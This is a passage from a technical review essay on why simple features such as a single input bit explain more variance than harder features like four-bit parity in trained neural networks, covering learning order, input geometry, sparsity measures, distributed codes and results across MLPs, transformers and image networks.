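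Arithmetic doesn't as easily explain XOR's effect on harder features. In this simplified picture, replacing an average feature with a weaker one should raise the share of all the others, including the hard ones. The harder features lost variance instead, which suggests real competition between features. However, the training set was small for this task, and the networks learned the hardest feature reliably only when the other three were all single bits. Some of the hard features may have explained little variance because the networks hadn't learned them well.

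### The geometry of the inputs

Other researchers have explained similar effects through the arrangement of the inputs. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes. They measured what they call target alignment, which is how closely the similarities between hidden representations match the similarities between the correct labels.

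When the clusters were equally far apart, the outcome depended on the activation function. Networks with tanh units, whose activations level off at both ends, learned representations that mostly followed the labels, while ReLU networks kept more of the inputs' arrangement. A ReLU unit learns only from inputs that activate it, so a slight initial preference for one cluster tends to grow. A tanh unit that already responds strongly to a cluster has a small gradient because its curve is flat there, so its preference stops growing. To check this explanation, Alleman and colleagues capped the ReLU at 1 so that it also levelled off at both ends, and the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks.

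For XOR, target alignment was low with both activation functions. If the clusters are x₁ and x₂ in one class and x₃ and x₄ in the other, the natural direction for separating the classes is x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄. In an easy task, the units' incoming weights can all grow along this direction. In XOR, each class occupies opposite corners of a square, so both classes have the same centre and this sum is zero. Alleman and colleagues found that the units instead came to distinguish between clusters within the same class.

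This may explain why parity's activity spreads out while A's stays concentrated. Many units can grow along a single direction for A, but for parity, different units have to respond to different patterns of the parity bits. This supports the many-codes explanation, although these networks had only one hidden layer and learned XOR without an easy feature beside it.

With more layers, a network can gradually rearrange its inputs to match the labels. Alleman and colleagues trained networks with five or ten hidden layers on 32 clusters and five labels that no straight cut could separate. Target alignment rose from layer to layer and ended higher in the tanh networks than in the ReLU networks. A and the parity have equally simple outputs and differ only in how they depend on the inputs, so a network whose internal representation follows its outputs more closely should have a smaller gap between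 the two features. Lampinen and colleagues did find slightly smaller gaps with tanh units than with leaky ReLU units.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out a more quantitative theory for networks without nonlinear units. Their inputs have two yes-or-no features, such as shape and colour, and the XOR of the two is a third component. Let r be the variance due to XOR divided by the variance due to shape. At the end of training, a network with one hidden layer has

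r(hidden) = √( r(input) × r(target) )

Suppose the outputs require shape and XOR equally, so r(target) = 1, but XOR has only 1% as much variance as shape in the inputs. XOR then has 10% as much variance as shape in the hidden layer. Equal importance at the output only partly compensates for a weaker signal at the input. The 1% figure is illustrative, but it shows how a tenfold gap could arise even if training had no preference for simple functions as such.

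The theory can't apply directly to the raw bits, because no weighted sum of them contains any XOR signal. r(input) would therefore be zero, and a network without nonlinear units could never learn XOR. At best, the formula describes layers after some nonlinear units have created a weak XOR signal. Yang and colleagues also treat XOR mainly as noise that interferes with the representation of shape, so applying their result to a network trained to output XOR extends their argument.

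With that caution, we can compare it with the experiments. For a network with L hidden layers, the theory implies that the last one has

r(hidden) = r(input)^(1/(L+1)) × r(target)^(L/(L+1))

Giving feature A four input positions instead of one makes its input variance four times as large. With four hidden layers, this should widen the gap by a factor of 4^(1/5), or about 1.3. Consistent with this estimate, Lampinen and colleagues found that the extra copies widened the gap slightly and that a similar gap appeared without them.

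Lampinen and colleagues found somewhat larger gaps in deeper MLPs, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In the theory, extra layers bring the hidden ratio closer to the target ratio, so a ratio of 1% at the input becomes 10% with one hidden layer and 40% with four. The mismatch may arise because the networks in the experiments had to create the parity signal themselves, a step the theory leaves out.

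Yang and colleagues also find that the final ratio doesn't depend on the starting weights. If that held for MLPs, any advantage from training on the parity first would eventually fade. It hadn't faded by the end of the experiments, but the theory allows for very slow convergence. When the starting weights are small, shape can dominate for a long time while XOR is almost absent. This may be why Lampinen and colleagues found larger gaps with smaller starting weights.

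Yang and colleagues show mathematically that representations in ReLU networks depend less on the targets and more on the inputs, which agrees with experiments by Alleman and colleagues. Both groups' results suggest that equal outputs do little to equalise representations in the kind of network Lampinen and colleagues used.

### Early features in language models

The learning-order explanation has some support from a much more realistic setting. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) studied two Pythia language models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. At seven points during training, they fitted sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a model's activity from a few active entries in a large dictionary. They treated these entries as the model's features and matched them from one point to the next.

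About 50 features in each model stayed stable for most of training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, 73% of these features were already present in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one. To see how much the models relied on these features, Stecher and colleagues removed them all at once and measured the increase in prediction loss. They compared this with the increase from removing a similar number of less persistent features that came from the same layers and were about equally general.

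| Model | Loss increase without persistent features | Loss increase without less persistent features |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 410 million parameters | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap for the smaller model but not for the larger one. About a third of the persistent features were already weakly active before training, much as A can be read from an untrained MLP.

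These results fit the idea that early features end up with a larger role, but they don't show that being early is the cause, because Stecher and colleagues didn't change the order in which the models learned features. Features that help to predict many words may both form early and matter more at the end because they are more useful. In the MLP experiments, by contrast, A and the parity were equally useful by design. Stecher and colleagues also measured effects on loss, and a feature can affect the loss strongly while explaining little variance.

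### Is it a bias?

Lampinen and colleagues call the difference in variance between the easy feature A and the parity a bias because both features have the same computational role. They define this role as what a feature contributes to the output once the network has computed the feature's value. Each feature determines one output, so their roles don't explain the difference in variance.

An obvious objection to calling this difference a bias is that parity takes intermediate steps to compute and the easy feature A doesn't, so we should expect the network's activity to differ. A layer that still contains some of those steps reflects the computation the network had to do, whereas "bias" implies that the network fell short of some standard.

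In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues accepted that one could reasonably say that a feature's complexity changes its computational role. They said this depends on where we draw the line between the problem a system solves and its method for solving it. They chose one convention for clarity and didn't think another would fundamentally change their findings.

Lampinen and colleagues concede more in their 2025 paper. They write that they are sympathetic to the objection, and they agree that the gap reflects real differences between the features and has real effects, such as the smaller push needed to flip the parity answers. They are now mainly concerned with what researchers infer from the gap. Anyone who treats variance as a measure of importance will underrate the parity, whether or not we call the representation biased.

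That claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open what an unbiased layer would look like. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every combination of weights that solves a given task in linear networks with one hidden layer. Many of these solutions allow almost any hidden representation, so the task alone determines little about the representation. In one example, the network sorts items into a hierarchy perfectly while its hidden representations of the items form the outline of an elephant.

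The task determines the similarities between hidden representations only under further conditions, such as minimising the total size of the activations and readout weights. Braun and colleagues also prove that a network can generalise well or be robust to noisy inputs without using such a task-specific representation, but must use one to be robust to noise in its weights.

Their minimum-size condition gives one possible standard for the penultimate layer. Suppose one unit carries A with strength a and another carries the parity with strength b, where both features are ±1 and both outputs must equal ±c. The readout weights are then c/a and c/b, and the total to minimise is

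a² + c²/a² + b² + c²/b²

The minimum is at a² = b² = c, so each feature explains half of the variance. Compared with this equal split, the trained network clearly represents A more strongly.

The result changes if we include the squared weight that the earlier layers need to produce each signal. Suppose a parity signal needs m times as much as an equally strong signal for A. The term b² becomes mb², and the best value of b² falls to c/√m. If m is 100, the network with the least total squared weight has ten times as much variance due to A as to parity, which is about the gap that Lampinen and colleagues found. Nobody has measured m for their network, and a real MLP wouldn't follow such a simple formula. But the example shows that a gap that counts as a bias when we consider only the penultimate layer can be an efficient use of weights across the whole network.

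## Are harder features encoded in a more distributed way?

A feature can be distributed over a network in at least three senses. Its signal can be spread across many units of a layer, the activity that goes with it can vary in many independent directions, or the computation that produces it can use many weights. The four-bit parity may be more distributed than the easy bit A in one sense and less distributed in another.

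### Units and directions

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) borrows an example from Thorpe (1989) in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects. A local code has one neuron for each object. A compositional code needs eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, and each object turns on two of them. A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on/off values have sixteen combinations.

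The compositional and dense codes both use several neurons for one object. Composition builds the object from independent features, each with its own neuron or direction, while superposition fits more items into a layer than it has neurons by letting their codes overlap. Olah argues that the two compete for the same space. A layer of m on/off neurons has 2^m states. If features can occur in any combination, m of them use every state, so the layer has no room for more. Items that never occur together need only one state each, so up to 2^m of them fit, but telling them apart then takes a nonlinear step.

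Olah also mentions a trivial sense of "distributed", in which a code is just a rotated version of a simpler one. If one unit carries parity as ±1, rotating the layer can spread it over 64 units that each carry it as ±1/8. The total variance is the same, and the activity still varies along one line.

Rotation and superposition therefore affect how many units carry a feature, while composition affects how many directions its activity spans. In each of the following layers, a weighted sum can recover the four-bit parity. The parity readout always uses one direction, so the last column counts the directions spanned by all activity that depends on the four parity bits.

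| Layer | Units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| One unit carries parity | 1 | 1 |
| 64 units each carry an eighth of it | 64 | 1 |
| Counting code | 4 | 4 |
| Sixteen pattern detectors | 16 | 15 |

The detectors' activations vary along only fifteen independent directions because they always add up to 1. The detectors are a local code for the sixteen patterns, while the raw bits W, X, Y and Z are a dense code. The dense code wouldn't work in the penultimate layer, because parity has to be recovered from that layer by a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of the raw bits gives parity.

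### A score for sparsity

Lampinen and colleagues found that harder features have sparser representations, meaning that fewer units contribute to reading them out. To measure this, Lampinen and colleagues rescale every unit to a variance of 1 and fit a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, to decode the feature. Let aᵢ be the absolute value of the probe's coefficient for unit i. The softmax function turns these values into shares that add up to 1:

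pᵢ = e^(aᵢ) ÷ (e^(a₁) + … + e^(a_N))

The score is 1 − H ÷ ln N, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the shares and N is the number of units. It is 0 when every unit contributes equally and close to 1 when one unit dominates.

Harder features scored higher than A on average over ten runs, even when the network had learned the hard feature first. The plotted scores lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.25. In a layer of 64 units, a score of 0.1 has the same entropy as equal contributions from 42 units, and a score of 0.25 the same as equal contributions from 23. If the score is a reliable measure, even the sparser features are far from being encoded in a single unit each.

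A problem with the score is that the softmax makes it depend on how large the coefficients are, as well as on how evenly they are spread. Here are the scores of four probes that each have a nonzero coefficient on only one of 64 units.

| Coefficient on the one unit used | Sparsity score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

This matters because a weak signal tends to require larger coefficients. The average representations for odd and even parity are about a third as far apart as those for the two values of A, so a probe needs coefficients about three times as large to predict parity with equal confidence. Suppose both probes use the same sixteen units equally, with coefficients of 1 for A and 3 for parity. The score is then 0.03 for A and 0.21 for parity, even though the two features are spread over the layer in the same way.

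*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) sets out six criteria for such measures and finds that only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, meets all six. Two of the requirements listed in *Causality as a unifying approach between activation and connectivity analysis of fMRI* (2011) are that multiplying all the coefficients by the same number should not change sparsity, and that adding the same constant to all of them should lower it. The softmax score fails both tests. Adding 100 to every aᵢ does not change the score, because the factor e^100 cancels, even though the coefficients are now nearly equal. In the sixteen-unit example, the Gini index is 0.75 for both features.

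This objection is an argument from the formula, not a published finding. It means the reported difference could be an artefact, but two other effects could push the scores in the opposite direction. Logistic regression often includes a penalty on large coefficients, and a strong enough penalty would give the weaker feature smaller coefficients, making it look less sparse. A probe also puts weight on units that carry no parity. If one unit carries 2A + 0.2P and another carries 2A, the probe for the parity P subtracts the second from the first, so both get weights of about the same size. Recomputing the scores with the Gini index would remove the effect of scale, but not the effect of weight on units without parity.

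### Parity in single units

Lampinen and colleagues analyzed one trained network without probes, by measuring how much variance each feature explained in each of the 64 units in the penultimate layer. Only some of the units that responded to A also began to respond to parity, mainly those that already varied most with A. In these units, the variance due to A grew while the network was learning parity, and most of them still varied more with A than with parity.

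The exceptions included a few units that started with at least as much signal about the parity bits as about A and became somewhat more selective for the parity bits. Many units also carried signals about other inputs, or about other functions of the relevant bits, and these signals grew too. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that some of these inputs may have correlated slightly with an output by chance in the training set, or that the growth is a by-product of learning.

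Lampinen and colleagues (2025) summarise the pattern by saying that more units encode the easy feature, A, than parity, and that the gap is largest in the most active units. This pattern is better evidence than the sparsity score that parity occupies fewer units, because it doesn't depend on the size of a probe's coefficients. But it is also hard to tell from this pattern whether parity is encoded in few units or just weakly. Sampling noise can push a weak feature's score below zero, so parity could be present in many more units at a level too low to detect.

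The layer has 64 units and only two outputs, so lack of space can't be why the two features share units. Superposition is also unlikely to be worthwhile here. Olah notes that it works best when features are rarely active at the same time, but A and the parity are each true half the time.

### How a feature can take up fewer units and more directions

In Lampinen and colleagues' many-codes explanation, a wide layer spreads the variance of a hard feature over more dimensions. This is compatible with a sparser representation because sparsity here refers to units, not directions.

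In a hypothetical layer of 64 units, sixteen are pattern detectors for the parity bits. All 64 units also add 0.2 to their activations when A is 1.

| Signal | Units | Directions | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 1 | 41% |
| All patterns of the parity bits | 16 | 15 | 59% |
| Parity alone | 16 | 1 | 4% |

A changes each unit's activity only slightly, but the effect adds up because all 64 units change together. The detectors are a quarter of the units, and no two of them are active on the same input. Their activity is therefore spread over fifteen directions, and parity accounts for only a fifteenth of it. Parity involves fewer units than A, but the activity that supports it is spread over more directions.

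The ten-to-one ratio between A and parity in this layer resembles the measured gap only because 0.2 is a convenient choice. A explained more variance than all the patterns of the parity bits combined in the trained network, but it doesn't in this layer.

Parity can also explain a small share of the variance without dilution, when activity varies mostly along one direction. A common measure of how many directions matter is the participation ratio, the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal components (the perpendicular directions in which the activity varies most). It is 15 for the sixteen detectors but only 1.1 for the four-unit counting code, where nearly all the variation in activity follows the number of ones. Parity explains about 1% of the variance in the counting code, less than in the detector code, because the variance along that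 one direction is so large.

Parity's measured share is at least about a tenth of the activity that depends on its four bits, which loosely limits how diluted it can be. If the network divided this activity equally among several directions, with parity as one of them, there could be at most about ten directions. A direct test would average the representations for each of the sixteen bit patterns and count the directions in which those averages vary.

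### Overlapping codes in trained networks

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for distributed features in the signs of a network's weights instead of in its activity. They propose that a network computes "x₃ AND x₆" by giving both inputs positive weights into the same set of units, which they call a feature channel code. Each unit in the set computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − b) for some threshold b. Codes for different features can overlap, as long as any two share few enough units that the next layer can separate them.

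A network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units was trained on a formula that is true when both inputs in at least one of eight pairs are on. The codes for the pairs had the predicted form. One pair's code consisted of six hidden units, another's of five and another's of four, and a single unit belonged to the codes for four pairs. Two inputs from different pairs shared fewer units and gave a weaker signal when both were on. In one case they shared two units, compared with six for a true pair.

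Units with negative output weights suppressed the remaining false signals. In most of these units, the two inputs of a pair had weights of opposite sign, which cancel when both inputs are on and leave a signal when only one is. Adler and colleagues describe these units as essentially computing XOR, although the formula contains only ANDs and ORs.

The network had sixteen units for eight ANDs, enough to give each AND its own unit. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones. This hypothesis would also explain why parity and A share units in a layer with plenty of units.

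The number of units that encode a feature depends on how much else the layer has to compute. In networks with 64 hidden units and 32 inputs, about fourteen units encoded each AND of four inputs when the network had four ANDs to learn, and this number fell as the number of ANDs grew. Roughly half of the hidden units had positive output weights, and roughly half of the weights into those units were positive. Each AND uses four positive weights in every unit that encodes it, so a layer with j hidden units, ℓ inputs and k ANDs has room for about jℓ/(16k) units per AND. When j, ℓ and k are all 32, this comes to 2, which matches what the networks achieved. Errors began once the average number of units per AND fell below a threshold between 1.5 and 2.

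If we ignore overlaps, the same calculation shows that the code for an AND of two inputs can use twice as many units as the code for an AND of four. In a crowded layer, more complex features could therefore be encoded more sparsely simply because they need more weights per unit. This can't explain the sparser parity signal that Lampinen and colleagues found, because their layer wasn't crowded.

Parity would also suit this kind of code poorly. Each of its eight odd patterns needs a different combination of signs on the same four weights, and a unit can have only one combination. The codes for different patterns could therefore never share a unit, while the ANDs in these experiments can because they mostly involve different inputs.

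However, nonlinear features aren't always confined to a few units. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small network that approximates many ANDs at once. Its output layer reads each AND from a dense combination of neurons. Training only the output layer, with the first layer fixed at random values, gave a similar pattern of readout weights. A random mixture of the inputs may therefore be enough to spread an AND across many neurons, though with some error.

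### Counting the features in a layer

Another approach is to estimate the total number of features a layer holds. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and measures each dictionary entry's share of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is e^H, where H is the entropy of these shares. Four entries with equal shares count as 4 effective features, while one entry with 97% and three with 1% each count as about 1.2. A layer uses superposition if it has more effective features than units.

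Bereska and colleagues applied this to small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence. The feature count settled at 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. When they forced the activity into fewer dimensions than this count, the networks started to fail instead of packing in more features per dimension. They think this is because superposition requires most features to be inactive on most inputs, and these tasks need the same features nearly all the time. The same reasoning would apply to A and the parity.

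These counts describe a whole layer and don't measure how widely it spreads any one feature. They also depend on the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using them mainly to compare networks measured in the same way.

Bereska and colleagues trained MLPs on three parity tasks of four bits each, with extra input bits to indicate which task to do. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, cut the number of effective features by up to half. Earlier work had found that dropout makes networks store each feature in several units as a safeguard. Bereska and colleagues suggest that these copies leave less room for other features. A layer can then be more distributed, in that it uses more units per feature, while holding fewer features. But accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so poorer learning may explain part of the drop in features.

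In a network learning to add numbers modulo 53, the count fell sharply when the network began to generalise. This drop resembles the shrinking subnetwork that Merrill and colleagues found for parity, but the evidence is a single run on a different task.

### Weights and shared circuits

Computing a feature can take many components even if the result ends up in one unit. The counting network for four-bit parity has 23 non-zero weights and constants, whereas a network can output A with a single weight. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a transformer with one attention layer needs at least k attention heads (separate attention computations that run in parallel) to compute the parity of k bits, however large its other parts are. It also proves that k heads are enough.

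Computing features in superposition also takes more units than storing them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* compares the two for layers with only a few features active at once. Storing d features takes on the order of log d dimensions, while the best construction it describes for computing the ANDs of d pairs takes on the order of √d · log d neurons. For a million features, computing takes a thousand times as many units as storing, ignoring constant factors.

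A trained network may spread a computation over more weights than it needs, and may use the same weights for several computations. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies this with a set of related parity tasks. Control bits in the input select one group of the other bits (an atomic task) or several groups (a composite task), and the correct answer is the parity of all the selected bits.

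In their first experiment, the composite task was the parity of sixteen bits in four groups. When the training data also included the four atomic tasks, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task within two billion examples. None learned it when trained on the composite task alone. Probably the first hidden layer computes the parity of each group and the second combines the results. With only one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and they learned much more slowly. If this explanation is right, the hard feature relies on the weights that compute the easier ones.

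Michaud and colleagues then tested whether they could separate two composite skills, each a parity of nine bits built from its own three atomic tasks. They removed the hidden units that mattered least to one skill until accuracy on it fell below 98%. If each skill had its own units, this should have destroyed the other skill. But a little further training often brought back some of the other skill. How entangled the skills were varied greatly with the random starting weights, and in some networks the two could be fully separated.

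The entanglement wasn't necessary for the task. Michaud and colleagues trained a network further on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of a unit to zero together. They could then remove more units without losing that skill, and they couldn't recover the other skill at any level of pruning. The extra training left out the other skill, so the penalty may not be the only cause. The two skills were also equally hard, so we can't tell from this experiment whether harder skills are more entangled than easy ones.

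Whether a hard feature reuses the circuits of simpler ones can depend on the training data. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat trained networks on pairs of related tasks. The "parent" task was the parity of a few bits. The "child" task was the NAND of the parent's answer and the parity of some other bits, which is true unless both are true. The networks learned the parents first when child tasks were 1.1 times as common as parent tasks, which would let the children build on them. When child tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently without building on the parents. They inferred this from the order of learning and the loss curves over three runs, and did not trace the circuits.

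The clearest difference between the four-bit parity and A is that parity needs more weights in any network that computes it from the raw bits. The single-unit analysis suggests that parity occupies fewer units than A, but weak signals are easy to miss and the sparsity score may exaggerate the difference. Parity probably involves more directions of activity, since A needs only one, but nobody has yet counted them in the trained network.

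## Does the gap appear in other architectures and tasks?

The tenfold gap between the easy bit A and the four-bit parity comes from one small MLP and one artificial task. Lampinen and colleagues also varied the MLP and made similar measurements in transformers that read letters, brackets or sentences and in networks that classify images. Easier features usually explained more variance near the output, with clear exceptions. However, "harder" meant different things in different experiments, and only some of the hard features were parities.

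| Network and input | Easier feature | Harder feature | Is the harder feature a parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, random bits | One bit | Odd number of ones among four bits | Yes |
| Transformer, letters | Exact match to a target | Odd number of matching letters | Yes, of four match-or-not bits |
| Transformer, brackets | Type of the first bracket | Deepest level of nesting | No |
| Transformer, sentences | Tense | Which noun is the main subject | No |
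| Image network, one object | Colour | Shape | No |
| Image network, three objects | Colour of one object | Whether two other objects share a colour | Nearly: with two colours, it is XOR negated |

### Other MLPs

Without dropout, every optimiser that Lampinen and colleagues tried produced a large gap in A's favour. The gap changed little with layer width or with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can skip the layer. Greater depth and small starting weights widened the gap, and tanh units narrowed it slightly.

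With Adam and several other common optimisers, moderate or high dropout removed the gap or left the parity explaining slightly more variance than A, but only once training had converged. Earlier, when the networks already got the parity right on 90–95% of new inputs, A still explained more. With plain gradient descent and AdaGrad, a related method, A explained more variance whenever the networks learned the task, although moderate dropout narrowed the gap.

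One untested explanation is that dropout makes it risky to recover a weak signal by subtraction. In the earlier example, a readout finds the parity P by subtracting a unit that carries 2A from one that carries 2A + 0.2P. If dropout switches off the 2A unit, the readout receives 2A + 0.2P, whose sign depends only on A, and the parity answer is wrong half the time. The network can avoid such errors by strengthening the parity signal or moving it to units that carry less of A. This would happen late in training, because it helps only once the network has a parity signal to protect.

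Lampinen and colleagues (2025) write that the biases generally persist under dropout and different optimisers. Their transformer results support this, since the bias towards simpler features persisted under dropout. But the results with Adam in MLPs are a substantial exception, because Adam is one of the most widely used optimisers.

Weight decay can also change how much variance a feature explains. In a simulation from *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units learned to recover two coordinates from 256 cosine functions of them. The coordinates explained 78% of the variance in the network's final representation without weight decay and 99% with it, though a linear probe could decode them perfectly in both cases. The paper hypothesises that reading a weak signal requires large output weights, which weight decay penalises. The network had no competing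 hard feature, so we can't tell whether weight decay would narrow the gap between A and the parity.

### Parity in letter sequences

The transformer experiment closest to the original uses sequences of 40 letters, each from A to I. The sequence has eight groups of five letters, and the network answers one yes-or-no question about each group:

- Four questions ask whether the first one, two, three or four letters exactly match a target.
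- Three ask whether all but one of the first two, three or four letters match.
- One asks whether an odd number of the first four letters match.

If each match counts as a bit, the last question asks for a four-bit parity, and "all but one of two" is XOR.

Lampinen and colleagues trained networks in which an encoder reads the letters and a decoder outputs the eight answers one at a time. They used 128 datasets, with the answers in random order. They measured how much variance each feature explained just before the decoder's output, at the position where the decoder reports that feature. Simpler features explained more variance, as in the MLPs.

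Features also explained more variance when the decoder output them earlier. Perhaps later positions still encode the earlier answers, which would add variance unrelated to the current answer.

The parity in this task is much easier than parity on random bits, because a random letter matches its target only one time in nine. To balance the answers, the researchers redrew the relevant letters until they gave the desired answer. If every letter was equally likely in each draw, 98% of the odd examples contain exactly one match and 91% of the even examples contain none. The rule "odd if anything matches" is then right about 96% of the time, compared with 56% for four random bits.

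The transformers may therefore have learned something simpler than parity. Lampinen and colleagues report over 99% test accuracy, but this rules out the shortcut only if the figure is for the parity question alone. A network that used the shortcut for parity and got the other seven features right would average 99.5% across all eight.

In the encoder's last layer, no feature explained much of the variance. Features that involved more letters explained more, and more complex features explained less. This ranking is weak evidence of a bias that comes from training, because a layer that only copied the input would show the same pattern. If a layer had one on/off unit for each possible letter at each position, and every letter was equally likely in each draw, the four-letter match would explain about 3% of the variance, the one-letter match about 1% and the parity about 0.2%. The four-letter match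 explains more than the parity because a "yes" fixes all four letters, while an "odd" answer leaves all four uncertain.

Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers on one feature at a time. The ranking of features in the encoder changed little after the first few. Near the decoder's output, each new feature interfered with the earlier ones, and the order of learning seemed to matter less than in MLPs.

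Paren compared MLPs and transformers on parity, but measured accuracy instead of variance. In one test, the input contained five short parities that each agreed with the label 60% of the time and one longer parity that always agreed. With unlimited fresh examples, the MLPs learned to use longer reliable parities than they could with 8,000 examples, but the transformers often did worse than they had with 8,000 and failed to learn the reliable parity when it was long. In this test, a network can use any of the features to predict the same label, so it can leave out the hard one altogether, which it can't do when each feature has its own output.

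### Brackets and sentences

Lampinen and colleagues next trained transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The networks had to output the type of the first bracket and four features that depend on the nesting, such as the maximum depth. These four are harder because the network must track which brackets are open, but none of them is a parity.

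Just before the output, the first bracket's type explained much more variance than any nesting feature. In the encoder, maximum depth explained the most. The networks didn't learn every feature perfectly, but a feature didn't clearly explain more variance in runs where accuracy on it was higher.

In another experiment, the transformers read English sentences generated from a small grammar. Sentence structure, nested or sequential, explained the most variance in the encoder. Near the output, the strongest features were the identities of the nouns in particular roles, such as the main subject. Difficulty doesn't predict this result, because naming the subject is harder than reading the tense. The network has to work out the sentence's structure to name the subject, but it can read the tense from any verb because all the verbs in a sentence share it.

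Lampinen and colleagues point instead to the number of values each feature can take. Determining whether the subject is singular or plural requires the same parsing as naming the subject, but this feature has only two possible values and explained much less variance. The sentence's emotional tone, which has three possible values, also explained more variance than its tense, which has two.

Part of this effect follows from the geometry. If each of m equally common answers has its own perpendicular vector of length r, the feature's variance is r²(1 − 1/m). This rises from r²/2 for two answers towards r² for many, so it can account for a factor of two at most. The number of answers also can't explain the bracket result, where the strongest feature near the output had two possible values and depth had up to ten.

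### Colour, texture and shape

For the image experiments, Lampinen and colleagues generated pictures of a single object with one of ten colours, one of ten textures and one of ten shapes. They trained plain convolutional networks and ResNets, which have residual connections, to report all three properties. Both kinds of network apply the same small filters across the whole image.

Both networks learned colour most easily and shape most slowly. At the final pooling layer, which summarises the filters' responses across the image, colour explained the most variance in the plain network, but shape explained the most in the ResNet. Colour led briefly early in the ResNet's training before shape overtook it, so this result contradicts both the simplicity pattern and the idea that whatever a network learns first stays strongest. The differences were smaller at the penultimate layer in both networks.

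The researchers suggest that residual connections may favour features that depend on a larger area of the image. Residual MLPs still represented A more strongly than the parity, but their inputs have no spatial layout, so those networks can't be used to test this idea.

The ResNet result proved fragile in two follow-up experiments. Reducing the possible answers for each property from ten to two shrank shape's lead but didn't remove it. Adding two more objects, which the network had to ignore, put colour and texture ahead of shape, so the order can change with what else is in the picture even when the architecture stays the same.

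### Same or different

Judging whether two things are the same is the closest visual counterpart of XOR. Lampinen and colleagues used pictures of three objects to train both kinds of image network to classify the colour, texture and shape of one object, and whether the other two matched in each property. Every question had two possible answers. In both networks, the basic properties explained more variance at the pooling layer than the relations did.

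By the penultimate layer, the difference was very small, even though the MLP had its tenfold gap at that layer. The relations may be weak at the pooling layer only because the network hasn't fully computed them yet. A nonlinear hidden layer follows the pooling layer, and the network can finish comparing the objects there.

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini et al., 2024) found a similar sequence in vision transformers pretrained on large image collections. In the harder task, the network saw two pairs of objects and had to judge whether both pairs showed the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, which is the negation of XOR. Two of the pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2, reached at least 97% accuracy on new images.

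In CLIP, attention in the first half of the layers stayed mostly within each object, and colour and shape occupied separate sets of directions. Later layers compared the objects. This shows that the relation between objects takes more steps to compute than their colour and shape, but Lepori and colleagues didn't measure how much variance the relation explained.

### Features of photographs

All of these tasks use artificial data. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) studied a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It extracted 10,000 directions from the penultimate layer, about five times as many as the layer has units, rather than choosing features in advance. These directions reproduced the layer well enough to preserve over 99% of the network's predictions.

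They define a feature's complexity by how late in the network it becomes linearly decodable. For a feature z and a network with n layers,

K = 1 − (1/n) · Σ Var(z) · R²(layer)

where R² is the share of the feature's variation that a linear probe on that layer can predict. Suppose z has a variance of 1 and the network has ten layers. If every layer predicts z with an R² of 0.9, K is 0.1. If only the last layer does and the others predict nothing, K is 0.91.

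The simplest features included grass, sky, lines and blurred backgrounds, and the most complex included whiskers and insect legs. More complex features tended to become decodable later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between complexity and learning time. This agrees with the part of the explanation for the MLP gap that concerns learning order.

Fel and colleagues then measured each feature's importance, meaning its average contribution to a class's score. After the first epoch (one pass through the training images), importance had no clear relation to complexity. After 90 epochs, simpler features were generally more important. The most important 1% of features also became decodable at earlier layers as training went on. Removing the complex features step by step still reduced accuracy, so they mattered collectively.

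Two further results resemble those for parity. When the researchers hid random units, complex features lost more of their signal than simpler ones did, which suggests that fewer units carry the complex features. They also changed more when the researchers added noise to the image.

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) cite this work as evidence of similar biases in larger models, but it is only partial support. Importance combines a feature's activity with the weights that read it out, so it isn't the same as variance explained. The features also differ in how widely they are useful, since grass or sky may help to identify many classes and whiskers only a few. The two studies aren't fully independent either, because Lampinen and Hermann co-wrote both.

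The complexity formula could create some of the link. A feature with low variance gets a high complexity score even if every layer can decode it, and it also tends to contribute little to the class scores. Fel and colleagues say the variance is typically around 1, which would limit this problem. There is also no clear relation after the first epoch, which suggests that the formula isn't the whole explanation.

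### Larger models

Research on pretrained vision transformers mostly shows which layers features appear in, not how strongly the network represents them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) labelled 6,600 features in three models and found colours mainly in early layers and objects in later ones. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) found a similar progression, except in the middle layers of DINOv2. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) suggests that DINOv2 may preserve edges and colours up to its last layers. If so, a large network can keep easy features long after it has computed harder ones.

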